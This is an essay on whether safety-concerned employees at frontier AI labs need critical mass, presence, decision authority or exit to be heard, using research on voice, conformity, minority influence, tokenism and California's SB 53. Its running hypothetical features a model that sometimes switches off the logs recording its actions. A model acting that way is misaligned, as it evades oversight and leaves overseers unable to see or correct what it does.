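# Does safety dissent inside AI labs need critical mass, or is presence enough?

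## What it takes for a safety concern to be heard inside an AI company

Safety dissent is an employee's objection, on grounds of harm or loss of control, to something an AI lab does or plans. A lab here is a company that develops frontier AI models, the most capable systems of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Employees who worry about the dangers of AI disagree about what makes their objections count. Some think presence is enough, meaning that a lab with at least a few safety-concerned employees, whatever their share or rank, will act differently from a lab with none. Others think a minority achieves little without critical mass, a number or share of like-minded people above which its influence rises sharply. A third group cares mainly about decision authority, the formal right to approve, delay or stop a training run, a release or a policy. And some expect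 most from exit, leaving the organisation or credibly threatening to.

The answer affects which job a worried researcher should take. Suppose she has offers from two labs, one with no sceptics on staff and one with ten. If presence is enough, the first lab is the better choice, because an eleventh sceptic would add little at the second. If dissent needs critical mass, a lone sceptic at the first lab will achieve nothing, and joining the second makes sense mainly if enough others are likely to follow.

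A hypothetical case helps distinguish the views. A lab of 1,000 people plans to release a new model in six weeks, and some of the staff think the model is unsafe. If nothing else about the lab differs, does the release go ahead as planned when there are 10 of them, 100 or 300?

### From the first doubt to the decision

Suppose an engineer testing a model finds that it sometimes switches off the logs that record its actions. The engineer can choose voice, which means speaking up inside an organisation to change what it does, or silence, which means knowingly withholding a concern from those who could act on it. If the engineer says nothing, nobody higher up will know about the problem. *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014), a review of the management research, treats silence as a loss to the organisation, which has to do without the employee's input.

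Most people with a safety concern would start with their manager. A detailed record of what happens next comes from health care. *The Voice Cultivation Process* (Satterstrom, Kerrissey and DiBenigno) followed one clinical team for 31 months and tracked 208 ideas that people raised with those above them. Most were rejected on the spot, but 49 were put into use after an apparent rejection. *Voice is not enough* (Satterstrom, Vogus and colleagues, 2024) reports that this took 41 to 74 weeks from the first proposal.

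The same article gives four common reasons for the early rejections. Some listeners thought the idea unimportant or impractical, often because it did not match management's priorities, and some did not understand the other person's work. In other cases, the idea would have taken away a task that someone more powerful considered theirs, or given such a person a task they did not want. All four could easily arise in the invented lab. The manager has a launch date to meet and may not know what the logs are for, and the repair would either take over a task that belongs to another team or give that team weeks of unplanned work.

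The comparison is loose, and it probably makes the engineer's chances look better than they are. A clinic can adopt a good idea a year late, but an objection to this release has to succeed within six weeks. Satterstrom and colleagues also report that listeners more readily accept ideas that build on existing practice, and that warning of harm is riskier than suggesting an improvement. The engineer is warning of harm, and the warning conflicts with the existing plan.

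A manager who takes the concern seriously may pass it to a review body, which some labs use to judge models before release, and from there it goes to the executive in charge of the launch. The executive has the right to say no, but may not control the decision in practice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of this difference, separating formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In the model, a superior learns the facts about the options with probability *E*, and a subordinate learns them with probability *e*. An informed superior picks the option she prefers. An uninformed superior accepts the subordinate's proposal if their interests are close enough, because choosing without the facts could turn out worse. The subordinate's proposal therefore determines the decision with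 probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If the executive learns the facts about one launch in five, and the launch team knows its options nine times in ten, the team's recommendation decides 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, of launches.

Overload and urgency both raise that figure, and a release six weeks away is likely to bring both. For the engineer, a lot then depends on whether the busy executive is accepting the launch team's recommendation or the safety reviewers'. Aghion and Tirole add that when subordinates and their superior want sufficiently different things, the subordinates may tell her less, for fear of how she will use what she learns.

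The board, which oversees the executive, has the same difficulty. Directors may have the power to overrule the executive but know little beyond what the executive tells them.

Staff can also raise concerns outside their management chain. OpenAI (2026) says its policy lets staff raise concerns with managers, human resources, compliance or legal staff, or through an anonymous Integrity Line that it opened in April 2024. Certain issues may go to the Audit Committee of its board. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* objects that the company's channels run through its legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf. OpenAI's own description lists the legal team among those who handle reports of possible violations.

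State law now adds another route. SB 53 (California, 2025) requires the largest developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risk, to send monthly updates to the person who reported, and to share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The engineer has about half a quarter, so a lab could follow the law and still release the model before any director had read the report.

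The channel is also narrower than it sounds. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, points out that only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" have protection when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. A court may have to decide whether that includes everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team. The risk must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A model that tampers with its logs meets that test only if someone can trace a path from the tampering to harm on that scale. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only one company, OpenAI, that was publicly known to be large enough for the channel requirement to apply. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that California was still deciding how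 to implement the law that November.

### Four meanings of "heard"

People say that a lab listened to its staff when any of four different things has happened. A concern is voiced when an engineer tells a manager about a problem with the logs. It is acknowledged when an executive writes back, shows that she has understood it and explains what she will do. It changes a decision when the lab delays a release by three weeks while a team repairs the logging. It changes policy lastingly when the lab adopts a rule that no model ships until it passes a test for tampering, and still applies the rule two years later under a different executive.

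Researchers have studied being heard separately from being able to speak. For *Overcoming walls and voids*, Kerrissey, Satterstrom and colleagues interviewed 24 nurses and nurse managers at four American hospitals about when they felt heard. Acknowledgement has some value even when the answer is no. Satterstrom and colleagues argue that a refusal with reasons lets the employee learn something and decide whether to drop the idea, replace it or keep pushing. The monthly updates in California's law guarantee acknowledgement at most, since the reporting procedure doesn't require a lab to change a release.

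Either of the last two outcomes can happen without the other. A lab may delay one model and then have the same argument over the next. It may also release on schedule, over the engineer's objection, and adopt the tampering test afterwards because the objection embarrassed it. Someone who looked only at the release date would count the first case as a success and the second as a failure, which is arguably backwards.

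Evidence about one outcome therefore doesn't automatically apply to another. An experiment in which a lone dissenter makes a group think harder is evidence about whether people will take a concern seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a company will give up three weeks of revenue.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the classic account of the choice between speaking up and leaving. When a firm or other organisation gets worse, its customers or members can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Hirschman saw voice as a way of "changing the objectionable state of affairs". *Towards an integration of employee voice and silence* (Nechanska, Hughes and Dundon, 2018) treats that phrase as the starting point for much later work. Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes people slower to leave and so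 gives voice more of a chance.

For AI labs, the most important point is that exit and voice also affect each other. A believable threat to resign makes a complaint harder to dismiss. Actual resignations can leave the fault in place with fewer complaints about it, because the first people to leave are often those who care most about quality and would have complained the loudest.

Hirschman revised part of this argument in a later article, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. The book had assumed that people generally lose nothing by leaving, except where loyalty comes in, while speaking up takes time, effort and sometimes money. Hirschman came to think that this had biased the book against voice, since for some people the effort of speaking up becomes a benefit. Neither assumption is reliable for an AI lab. An engineer who resigns may give up shares, colleagues and any further view of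 the model, while one who objects may find objecting worthwhile in itself and keep at it longer than the odds of success would justify.

This scheme has no separate category for silence. Nechanska and colleagues place it under either heading, because people without a voice may leave, or they may stay and put up with things in the hope of improvement. A low resignation rate is therefore poor evidence that staff are content.

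### What each view predicts

If presence is enough, the largest change in the invented case comes between no objectors and 10. Those 10 can supply a fact that the others lack or ask a question that nobody else would have asked, and once someone has done so, further objectors add little. But the 10 may not be in the room when a decision is made. If objectors were scattered at random, a launch group of ten would include at least one of them only about 10 per cent of the time when the company had 10, compared with 65 per cent when it had 100 and 97 per cent when it had 300. Real objectors are not scattered at random, and someone who thinks presence is enough will want them close to the decisions.

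On the critical-mass view, the 10 objectors achieve next to nothing. Colleagues may treat each of them as a token, someone whose group is so small that others see them as its representative, and discount what they say. The view also holds that influence jumps once there are enough objectors. If 300 objectors merely had three times the effect of 100, numbers would help but there would be no critical mass. A jump could arise if, for example, an objector in the launch group needs two allies there before the rest take the point seriously. By the same arithmetic, a random group of ten has about a 7 per cent chance of including at least three objectors if there are 100 in the company, and about a 62 per cent chance, nearly nine times as high, if there are 300.

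People who think authority matters most would first ask who can stop the release. A single objector in a group of 10 can stop it if she has a veto and is willing to use it, while 300 objectors without a veto cannot. On this view, the executive is free to decide what to do with a survey showing that 30 per cent of staff oppose the launch. The prediction is weaker if vetoes are hard to use alone, because the holder may then need the other objectors' support.

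When dissenters rely on the threat of quitting, their leverage depends on how much their departure would hurt the lab. Ten people who alone know how to keep a training run going may have more leverage than 300 whom the lab could replace within months. The threat must also be credible, and they can carry it out only once. If all 300 resign from a lab of 1,000 and it releases the model anyway, it will make its next decision with 700 people and, at least for a time, no objectors.

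These views are compatible up to a point. Presence might be enough to get a concern acknowledged, while only a veto gets a release delayed. The views conflict when they imply different changes. Adding objectors without changing who holds a veto should alter the outcome if critical mass matters, but should do very little if authority matters instead.

### Two traps in the evidence

These predictions are hard to test on real labs because the public record is skewed. Outsiders don't hear about it when the manager listens and a team repairs the logs before release, but many do when the lab ignores the engineer, who then resigns and writes an essay. The record therefore overrepresents objections that failed inside, and a tally drawn from it will make raising concerns internally look less effective than it is. But we can't simply adjust the tally in the labs' favour, because the record also omits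 concerns that nobody raised, and those are failures too.

Better figures are scarce. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a campaign appeal from mid-2025, asked labs to release both their policies and reports on how their whistleblowing systems performed. Without those reports, the public has to trust that companies deal with concerns well. California exempts employees' reports under SB 53 from its public records law. From January 2027, the state's attorney general must publish anonymised totals every year, but these will cover only reports the attorney general has reviewed, not concerns a lab settled internally. AIWI, the AI Whistleblowing Initiative, has invited staff at six labs to take an anonymous survey on how their employers manage risks and concerns, and plans to publish a report.

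Academic research does not fill this gap, partly because it defines voice narrowly. A second review, *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2022), defines it as informal, discretionary communication to people higher up in the organization, and excludes whistleblowing to outsiders. Researchers therefore mostly study internal conversations in other industries. AI labs keep such conversations private, and what the public knows about the labs comes largely from the disclosures to outsiders that this definition excludes.

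The other trap is to treat a minority of opinion like a visible minority. Much of the research on critical mass counts women among men, or members of one race among those of another, and everyone in such groups can see roughly how many there are. People who share an opinion can keep it to themselves. In the invented lab, 300 people may think the model unsafe while each of them supposes that there are about 10, and it is then unclear which number a theory of critical mass should use. Being able to hide also changes the burden of being in a minority, since a lone doubter can go unnoticed by saying nothing and a lone woman on a committee cannot. Opinions can also change in a week, while the make-up of a workforce changes at the pace of hiring. A threshold found by counting women on committees may still hold for safety dissent, but someone would have to show that separately, and would first have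 to find out how many dissenters there were.

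## The case that a few committed people are enough

Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, states the presence view plainly in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He imagines a rushed lab that occasionally mentions the risks of AI but doesn't take seriously the danger of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its makers never intended. Ten of its employees do take it seriously, but they have a small budget and little political support. Shlegeris thinks ten such people are "much better than zero" and could substantially reduce the risk from the lab if they were really thoughtful.

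The ten add safeguards themselves instead of having to win arguments for them. Shlegeris assumes that the lab works like many startups, where people who want something done can often just do it, and that the ten can keep adding safeguards as long as tolerating them is less trouble than firing them. Their measures have to use little computing power, because they might control only 3 per cent of the lab's supply. The measures also can't make colleagues' jobs harder, or the lab will undo them. The ten can also collect evidence of danger, in the hope of winning more support later, and use research by the much larger number of worried people outside the lab.

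On this view, the first few people matter most. In a reply to the essay, someone who advises staff thinking of leaving AI companies recommends staying if the company has very few safety people, depending on the person's skills. The adviser makes an exception for Anthropic, where one more person adds less because many employees would already try to put reasonable safeguards in place. This reasoning seems to favour the lab with no sceptics for the researcher with two job offers, although she would be the only sceptic there and Shlegeris's claim is about ten people.

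### How much could the ten get done?

Commenters disagreed first about how much computing power the ten people would get. Among roughly 1,000 researchers, they would get 1 per cent if the lab divided it by head count. The commenter who had persuaded Shlegeris to raise his estimate to 3 per cent argued that some of their projects would be useful to the company for other reasons, so they could ask for more than their share. Another estimated 0.3 per cent, arguing that the company must value the ten's projects less than everyone else's, or other researchers would already be working on them. The estimates differ tenfold, but even the commenter with the lowest figure thought it was enough for useful safety work.

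That commenter's main objection was that almost anything useful interferes with other people's work, since even finding out what another team is doing means bothering that team. Someone replied that this generalised too much from Google, whose systems are more complicated than most. The commenter also doubted that ten safety researchers picked at random would accomplish much, though a well-chosen ten might. Another participant conceded that at least some of them would need to be more politically savvy than AI safety people usually are. Others worried that the company might learn not to hire people who cause it problems, or move its most important work into a small trusted group.

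In the invented lab with a release six weeks away, ten people of this kind could perhaps repair the faulty logs themselves, if the repair affected only code they controlled. They couldn't delay the launch, because a delay would disrupt nearly everyone's work. Shlegeris's argument therefore supports presence as a way to make a lab somewhat safer even if no one in charge hears the concern. It gives much less reason to expect the ten to change a decision that other people care about, since they would have to change those people's minds.

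### Two people who kept saying green

Minority influence occurs when a smaller, disagreeing group changes a majority's views or behaviour. Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux published the classic experiment on it in 1969. As Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues (2016) describe it in *Minority Influence*, groups of six took a colour test, which showed that everyone had normal vision, and then named the colour of a series of blue slides that differed only in brightness. Two of the six were working for the experimenters. In some groups these two called every slide green, and in others they said green two thirds of the time and blue the rest. A control group answered privately, with nobody trying to influence them. Moscovici and Lage used the same task again in 1976 and added groups in which four of the six people worked for the experimenters.

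| Who called the blue slides green | "Green" answers from real participants, 1969 | "Green" answers from real participants, 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Two of six, every time | 8.42% | 10.07% |
| Two of six, inconsistently | 1.25% | 0.75% |
| Four of six, every time | – | 40.16% |
| Four of six, inconsistently | – | 12.07% |
| Nobody (control) | 0.25% | 1.22% |

Consistency accounted for most of the difference between a pair with some influence and a pair with none. But even a consistent pair had only a small influence. The real participants still said blue about nine times in ten, and even an inconsistent majority had slightly more influence than a consistent pair.

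The pair did better in a follow-up test, in which participants judged colours that ran gradually from blue to green. People who had heard the consistent pair started saying green earlier than the control group did. In 1976, only the consistent pair produced this shift. The consistent majority did not, although it had swayed people's answers during the group session. Some participants had apparently moved their own boundary between blue and green without agreeing with the pair out loud.

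However, two people out of six is a third of the group, which is not really a few. A third of the invented lab would be 333 employees, more than the largest group of objectors in the example. The experiment is better evidence about two allies in a small meeting than about ten people in a large company.

Moscovici explained the effect of consistency through conflict. A group that disagrees wants to restore agreement, and the easiest way is for the dissenters to give in. If they keep giving the same answer and refuse every compromise, the others have to find another explanation for their behavior. Most still disagree openly because they don't want to join the deviants, but they may start to wonder whether the dissenters have noticed something, and look at the slide again. According to the theory, people who disagree with a majority concentrate instead on getting back into line, which they can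 do without thinking much about the slide.

Repetition alone doesn't produce this effect. In 1974 Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues had some confederates (people secretly working for the experimenters) answer "green" to every slide, while others said "green" to bright slides and "green-blue" to dim ones, or the reverse. The confederates whose answers varied with brightness won more agreement and seemed more confident to participants. A safety researcher who opposes every release may come across like the confederates who always said "green". She would probably do better to name a test in advance, object when a model fails it and support the release when a model passes.

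A dissenter also has to avoid seeming dogmatic. Gabriel Mugny gave people texts by political minorities that were equally consistent in their positions. Some were "absolutely" in favour of an extreme view on every theme, while others were only "rather" in favour on a few. The milder texts generally won more open agreement. In a few other experiments, a rigid minority moved people away from its position.

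### What one ally changes

A consistent dissenter first has to withstand the group. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, tested how well people do this without an ally. A student sat among six to eight others and said which of three lines matched a fourth. People working by themselves got this wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. On 12 of the 18 rounds, the others followed instructions to all give the same wrong answer. The 123 students tested went along with the group in 36.8 per cent of their answers on those rounds.

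In Asch's experiments, having an ally mattered far more than how large the opposing group was. When Asch gave the student one partner who answered truthfully, the student made a quarter as many errors as when facing the group alone. Without a partner, students made errors 3.6 per cent of the time against one opponent, 13.6 per cent against two and 31.8 per cent against three, but a group of 15 had no more effect than a group of three.

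The ally reduced errors even when wrong. In one version, the ally chose a line further from the truth than the majority's choice, and the student's errors still fell to 9 per cent. When a truthful partner joined the majority after six rounds, students gave in about as often as if they had been alone from the start. Errors rose less when the partner just left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean.

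Vernon Allen and David Wilder offered a partial explanation in 1980. They told participants that everyone else in a group said they would never go out of their way to help somebody if it meant giving up a pleasure of their own. Participants then took "go out of their way" to mean something like risking their lives, which let them agree. If one other person dissented, participants assumed that this person read the phrase in the ordinary way, as putting up with some inconvenience, and kept to that reading themselves. Similarly, if everyone else in a launch meeting says that a model's risks are "acceptable", a lone doubter may conclude that the word has some technical meaning she has missed. Having one colleague who is also puzzled would make it easier for her to ask.

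Going from one dissenter to two therefore matters a great deal to the argument that presence is enough. Asch's experiment shows that a second dissenter helps the first keep disagreeing, and Moscovici's pair had to keep disagreeing to have any effect. Asch's experiment can't show whether two dissenters would have persuaded the majority, because the majority's members were following instructions.

But the two objectors have to be in the same launch group. If the invented lab had 10 objectors scattered at random, a launch group of ten would include at least two of them about one time in 250. With 100 objectors, it would include at least two about a quarter of the time. A lab with only 10 objectors can avoid this problem by assigning two of them to the same launch, without hiring more.

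Asch's basic result has held up fairly well. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports an error rate of 33 per cent among 210 people in Bern, which fell to 25 per cent when correct answers earned money. On political questions, people conformed 38 per cent of the time. The paper also cites an analysis of 44 close replications with an average of 25 per cent. *Asch Conformity Experiment*, a Simply Psychology study guide, mentions one failed replication, a British study from 1980 that found almost no conformity. *Rethinking conformity and imitation* points out that even in Asch's original experiment, people told the truth about two thirds of the time with everyone against them. Lone sceptics are in a weak position, but many of them speak up anyway.

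### Real dissent and assigned dissent

Nemeth proposed that dissent helps by making people think more widely about the whole problem, rather than harder about the minority's position, as Moscovici expected. In her view, they might then find a good answer that the minority had also missed.

In 1983, Nemeth and Joel Wachtler asked groups of six to find a shape hidden in more complicated figures, one of them easy and the rest hard. Either two or four members of each group were working with the researchers, and they all picked the easy figure and the same hard one. The other participants copied these answers more often when four people gave them. When only two did, participants correctly found the shape in more figures that nobody had mentioned, whether the pair's hard figure was right or wrong. If that carries over to labs, an engineer who raises a mistaken concern about the logs could still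 lead a launch team to discover a fault somewhere else.

Appointing a devil's advocate to argue against a launch may not give a lab the same benefit. In 2001 Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers found that people who actually held a minority view stimulated more original thinking than people playing the part. A likely reason is that listeners know an appointed critic will stop when the meeting ends and risks nothing by objecting, so they have no cause to wonder why the critic would take the trouble. This is a reason for labs to employ people who are really worried about safety. The finding is about the quality of the discussion, though, and a group can think more widely about a release and still go ahead with it.

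### Agreement that people keep to themselves

Wendy Wood and colleagues combined 97 experiments on minority influence in a 1994 meta-analysis. Wood, Pool and colleagues (1996) returned to the results in *Self-Definition, Defensive Processing, and Influence*. Some experiments had measured whether people agreed with the minority in its presence, and some had asked them privately about the same issue. Others had used indirect questions, whose connection to the minority's message was hard to notice. For example, people who had heard that companies are mainly responsible for pollution might be asked whether they blamed individuals.

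Minorities had a small to moderate effect on people's answers to direct questions, and the effect was about the same in public and in private. Their effect on answers to indirect questions was significantly larger. Majorities were more persuasive than minorities on direct questions, both public and private, but the two were about equally persuasive on indirect ones.

People agreed with the minority no more in private than in public, so Wood and colleagues concluded that people don't want to side with a deviant group even in their own minds, rather than simply being afraid to agree in front of others. People showed this reluctance when the experimenters described the minority as an unusual social group, such as an international feminist organisation, but not when they described it only by its size, for instance as the 18 per cent of people who held a certain opinion. In a new experiment, Wood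 and colleagues told students that a minority group shared their opinion. Students who defined themselves partly by not belonging to that group then moved away from that opinion.

A safety team should probably worry about its members being seen as delegates of a movement. Colleagues who see them that way may resist, including some who had the same doubts to begin with, whereas colleagues may agree openly with people they see as engineers with an unpopular view of one release.

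The experiments found that minorities had less influence on open, direct agreement than on indirect questions. A small safety team may therefore have less influence on whether an executive delays a release at its request than on what the lab does later. A year on, the lab might adopt a stricter test when nobody remembers who first wanted it. Prislin (2022) notes in *Minority Influence*, a review of the field, that majorities often forget who started a change they have since adopted. If this happens in labs, people there may underestimate what dissenters achieved. That is hard to check, however, and convenient for an unsuccessful dissenter to believe.

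Other researchers have largely discredited one stronger claim about hidden influence. After looking at a colour, people see its complement on a white screen, yellow-orange after blue and red-purple after green. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) reported that when a minority called blue slides green, other participants' afterimages shifted towards red-purple, as though they had started to see green. A majority had no such effect. Two other teams repeated the experiment the same year, and one found the shift with majorities as well, while the other found it only among participants who suspected a trick. Robin Martin later noticed that the original slide contained a lot of green light. With a pure blue slide, the afterimage moved the other way. Participants had probably looked at the slide more carefully after hearing a strange answer, whether it came from a minority or a majority.

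### From coloured slides to a launch date

Participants lost nothing by calling a slide green, whereas a vice-president who delays a model may lose revenue, and the people asking for the delay work for her. Most of these differences make the objector's task harder.

Higher stakes alone could either reduce or increase conformity. Franzen and Mader's participants conformed less when money depended on the answer. Franzen and Mader also describe an earlier experiment in which participants had to identify people they had seen. Rewards for accuracy reduced conformity when the task was easy and increased it when the task was hard. Judging whether a new model is dangerous is hard, so higher stakes may well make people rely more on what everyone else thinks.

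A delay also goes against the interests of those who have to approve it. Butera and colleagues review a long dispute over whether people think harder about a minority's arguments or a majority's. Martin and Miles Hewstone found in 2003 that the answer depended on whether the message threatened the listener's interests. People examined the minority's arguments more closely on an issue that didn't threaten them, but gave more thought to the majority's when the message argued for something that would hurt them personally. A minority asking for a three-week delay is therefore at a disadvantage.

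Dissenters' influence also depends on whether listeners can easily dismiss them. When Mugny told some participants that a task like Asch's involved optical illusions, the minority had no effect on them, open or hidden, because they could assume it had fallen for the illusion. A launch team could dismiss safety researchers in a similar way if it thinks they are prone to imagining disasters. However, in two experiments by Barbara David and John Turner, minorities won people over later, in private, only when listeners saw them as members of their own group. Unlike outside critics, safety staff at least begin as colleagues.

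Dissenters in a lab have some advantages over the minorities psychologists study. Psychologists often define a minority as having no special competence or status, whereas a safety researcher may know more about the model than anyone else in the meeting. She can also bring new evidence to later meetings.

Prislin's main complaint is that the field never tested how minorities change societies, which is what Moscovici set out to explain. Most of the 271 experiments published between 1960 and 2020 measured what individuals thought after hearing a message. Studies of groups that had to reach a joint decision are closer to a launch meeting, and they frequently found that people openly changed their minds about the issue the minority had raised. But minorities prevailed only in what Prislin calls "rare circumstances", usually by making the majority doubt that it was right.

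The side a minority takes may matter as much as its size. In *Majority and minority influence*, Hutson-Comeaux asked six-person mock juries, split four to two, to decide a civil lawsuit. Both the verdicts and the jurors' opinions moved towards the faction that favoured "not liable". Two jurors presumably have an advantage if they argue for the verdict a court reaches when the case isn't proved. The launch team has that advantage in a lab where a release goes ahead unless somebody proves it dangerous.

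There is little evidence from labs themselves, but it supports the same conclusion. A researcher about to join a lab's safety team collected other people's views for *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab*, and concluded that a new employee might shift the outlook of her own team but would find it much harder to shift the whole organisation. The experiments also found their effects in small groups. On the evidence so far, a few committed people can probably get those they work with to take a concern seriously, but it is much more doubtful that they can persuade an executive to make a large sacrifice for it.

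### Speaking in public

Some people think that concerned staff could have more influence if they also spoke to the public. Ishual and Bagiński (2025) wrote *Safety researchers should take a public stance* for people who joined a lab to make AI safer, who believe that the race between labs could easily end in human extinction or loss of control, and who would prefer a ban on AGI (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). They want these staff to say so openly, and to add that a saner world would agree not to build dangerous systems until it knew how to do so safely.

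One argument for speaking out is that politicians may reasonably infer from researchers' silence that the experts have things under control. One supporter of speaking out also suggested that even 12 respected people inside a single lab would change what their colleagues felt able to say, and that the lab's leaders might in time find it easier to speak out too. In a lab of 1,000, 12 people are 1.2 per cent of the staff, well below the tipping point for groups in the best-known laboratory experiments.

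The number is more plausible than it looks if many colleagues already agree. A former employee of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued that few people in these organisations judge for themselves what is safe to say, and that most watch what everyone else is doing. In that case the 12 wouldn't need to convert anyone. They would make it easier for private doubters to speak up, as Asch's truthful partner did for the students. But if hardly anyone else has doubts, 12 people speaking up will mainly show how few people share their view.

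A safety researcher at Google DeepMind disagreed with the proposal. The researcher argued that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, already says such things, and that a few more voices would add little to a debate in which experts visibly disagree. The researcher would have been surprised if even 50 lab employees, out of thousands, had joined in. Senior managers who had to deal with the bad press might also come to see safety researchers in general as troublemakers, and listen to them less on decisions where their advice could have counted.

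The consequences of dissent seem to vary by lab. One Anthropic employee thought a global moratorium of a few decades would be much better than the present course, though probably not as good as a controlled slowdown. The employee reported regularly expressing such views inside the company with little social penalty, but didn't expect the same to be true at other labs. An OpenAI employee who opposed a ban still wanted colleagues to feel free to argue for one. But Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind tightened control over what staff could publish and post from around 2022. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering.

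The proposal is in some tension with Shlegeris's. His ten employees keep their freedom to act by not causing trouble, and publicly calling for a halt to the industry's main project would cause trouble. If a lab had a hundred concerned employees, some could speak out while others worked quietly. That would be difficult with only ten, because managers may not distinguish between the two groups.

The two sides disagreed less about speaking up inside the company. The DeepMind researcher was much more sympathetic to changing a lab's culture through memos and comments in internal channels, where most colleagues would see them and journalists probably wouldn't. The supporter who had proposed the 12 agreed that a brave attempt at this was probably worth even more than a public statement for researchers without a public profile.

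## The case that a minority needs numbers

An objector who posts a memo against a launch may find that her colleagues talk more about her than about the memo. In *Some Effects of Proportions on Group Life*, the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter (1977) attributed this kind of problem to how rare a person is in the group. She had studied a large corporation (pseudonym Indsco) that had recently begun to bring women into management. Women made up 20 of its 300 salespeople.

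Kanter sorted groups into four types. In a uniform group, everyone is of the same kind. In a skewed group, a large majority controls the culture, and the minority is a few tokens. In a tilted group, the minority is big enough for its members to form alliances and influence the culture, and other people start to see them as individuals. In a balanced group, people pay less attention to which kind each member is and more to what that member can do.

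Later writers disagree about where Kanter drew the lines. *Tokenism and Women in the Workplace* (Zimmer, 1988) puts the limit for skewed groups at a ratio of 85 to 15. *Gender Diversity in the Boardroom and Firm Performance* (Joecks, Pull and Vetter, 2012) puts it at 20 per cent and counts groups as tilted up to 40 per cent. On either version, the invented lab of 1,000 is skewed with 10 or 100 objectors and tilted with 300. In a launch group of ten, one objector is a token, two are on the border, and three are a minority with some chance of allies.

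### The only sceptic in the meeting

Kanter described three things that happen to tokens, one of which is visibility. People notice tokens more than they notice others, so tokens feel they have to perform well both for themselves and for everyone like them. Some respond by overachieving and others by underachieving. Suppose a product meeting has only one safety sceptic. Her colleagues remember the false alarm she raised in March, but not which engineer promised to fix the logs by April. She may spend a weekend collecting evidence for a minor objection, or save her objections for a case she is sure of, which may never come.

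Kanter also found that the majority exaggerates the contrast between itself and the tokens. Its members become more aware of what they have in common and leave the tokens out of informal conversations, including some that matter for getting ahead. In the product meeting, someone might joke about the end of the world whenever the sceptic speaks. The others might settle the launch date in a chat she isn't in.

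The last mechanism is assimilation, in which the majority distorts its view of a token to fit a stereotype. The saleswomen and managers Kanter studied often ended up in one of four roles, which she called the mother, the pet, the seductress and the iron maiden, and each limited a woman's chances of promotion. If the sceptic asks for another week of tests on the logs, her colleagues might hear a demand to stop building AI. They might also ask her for "the safety view" on a copyright question she knows nothing about.

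A token can try to become an insider, but Kanter thought this meant giving up other tokens' support in exchange for the majority's. A sceptic who wants to join the chat might criticise the safety team to show that she is reasonable. Two sceptics in a meeting therefore don't always support each other the way the truthful partner supported the student in Asch's experiment, because the partner had been instructed to tell the truth and had no career to protect.

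### Low numbers or low status

In *Men and Women of the Corporation* (1977), Kanter argued that rarity, rather than being a woman, produced these effects. If so, the theory should apply to anyone who is heavily outnumbered, including safety staff. But all the senior women at Indsco were in a small minority, so Kanter couldn't compare them with women in larger minorities. She supported the general claim with an interview with a blind man, a study of male nurses and a film experiment in which viewers paid more attention to a black man in an otherwise white group than to any of the white men. As Zimmer points out, no film showed one white person in a black group.

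Zimmer's main objection is that men often benefit from being tokens. When men were 15 per cent of elementary school teachers in the United States, they were 79 per cent of the principals. Men made up 1 per cent of nurses but were heavily overrepresented among nursing directors. One male nurse reported that male doctors singled him out as the most competent nurse and kept him informed about patients who weren't his. He was as visible as any token in Kanter's theory, and his visibility got him better information. Zimmer concludes that women suffer in male workplaces mainly because men think less of them, and that hiring more women won't change this by itself.

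Studies comparing groups of different make-up give Kanter's theory mixed support. The most favourable study Zimmer found, by Eve Spangler and colleagues, compared two law schools, one with 20 per cent women and the other with 33 per cent. Women at the school with fewer women got lower grades than the men, spoke less in class and thought more about leaving. But that school was also elite and the other wasn't, which might explain the difference. Scott South and colleagues compared work groups within one organisation and found that token women had as much contact with male colleagues and supervisors as other women did. Anthony Dworkin and colleagues found that token schoolteachers were less committed and more alienated, but only when people of lower status joined a higher-status group.

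Hewstone, Crisp and colleagues (2006), in *Tokens in the Tower*, review this dispute and report two studies of academics. They credit the psychologist Janice Yoder with showing that Kanter had mixed up low numbers with low status, working in a job considered wrong for one's sex, and being among the first to enter it. They conclude from the literature that the harm is greatest when a small group also has low status or a stigma, and is entering an occupation where others think it doesn't belong.

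The first study compared settings where women were a tiny minority with settings where they were a larger one. The proportion of women affected only one measure, how alike people thought the members of each sex were. Both men and women saw the women as more alike than the men, especially where women were rarest. The second study added balanced settings and some with more women than men. The smaller people's own group was, the less impact and status they thought it had. This decline was linear, which fits a steady benefit from numbers better than a jump in influence at a critical mass.

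If Zimmer and Yoder are right, a lab's opinion of safety researchers matters more than how many it employs. In a lab that admires them, a lone safety researcher in a launch meeting might do as well as the male nurse. If engineers think of them as people who couldn't get a job building models, ten might still have trouble.

### Three women on a board

Much of the research that names a number concerns company boards. For *Critical Mass on Corporate Boards*, Kramer, Konrad and Erkut (2006) interviewed 50 women directors, 12 chief executives and seven corporate secretaries from the thousand largest American companies. Women who had been the only woman on a board described male directors who didn't listen to them, left them out of socialising and even of some discussions about decisions, and treated whatever they said as the "woman's point of view". When a board had two women, each could make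 sure the board heard the other, often just by picking up a topic the other had raised. But everyone was still conscious of gender in ways that kept the two from working together as well as they might.

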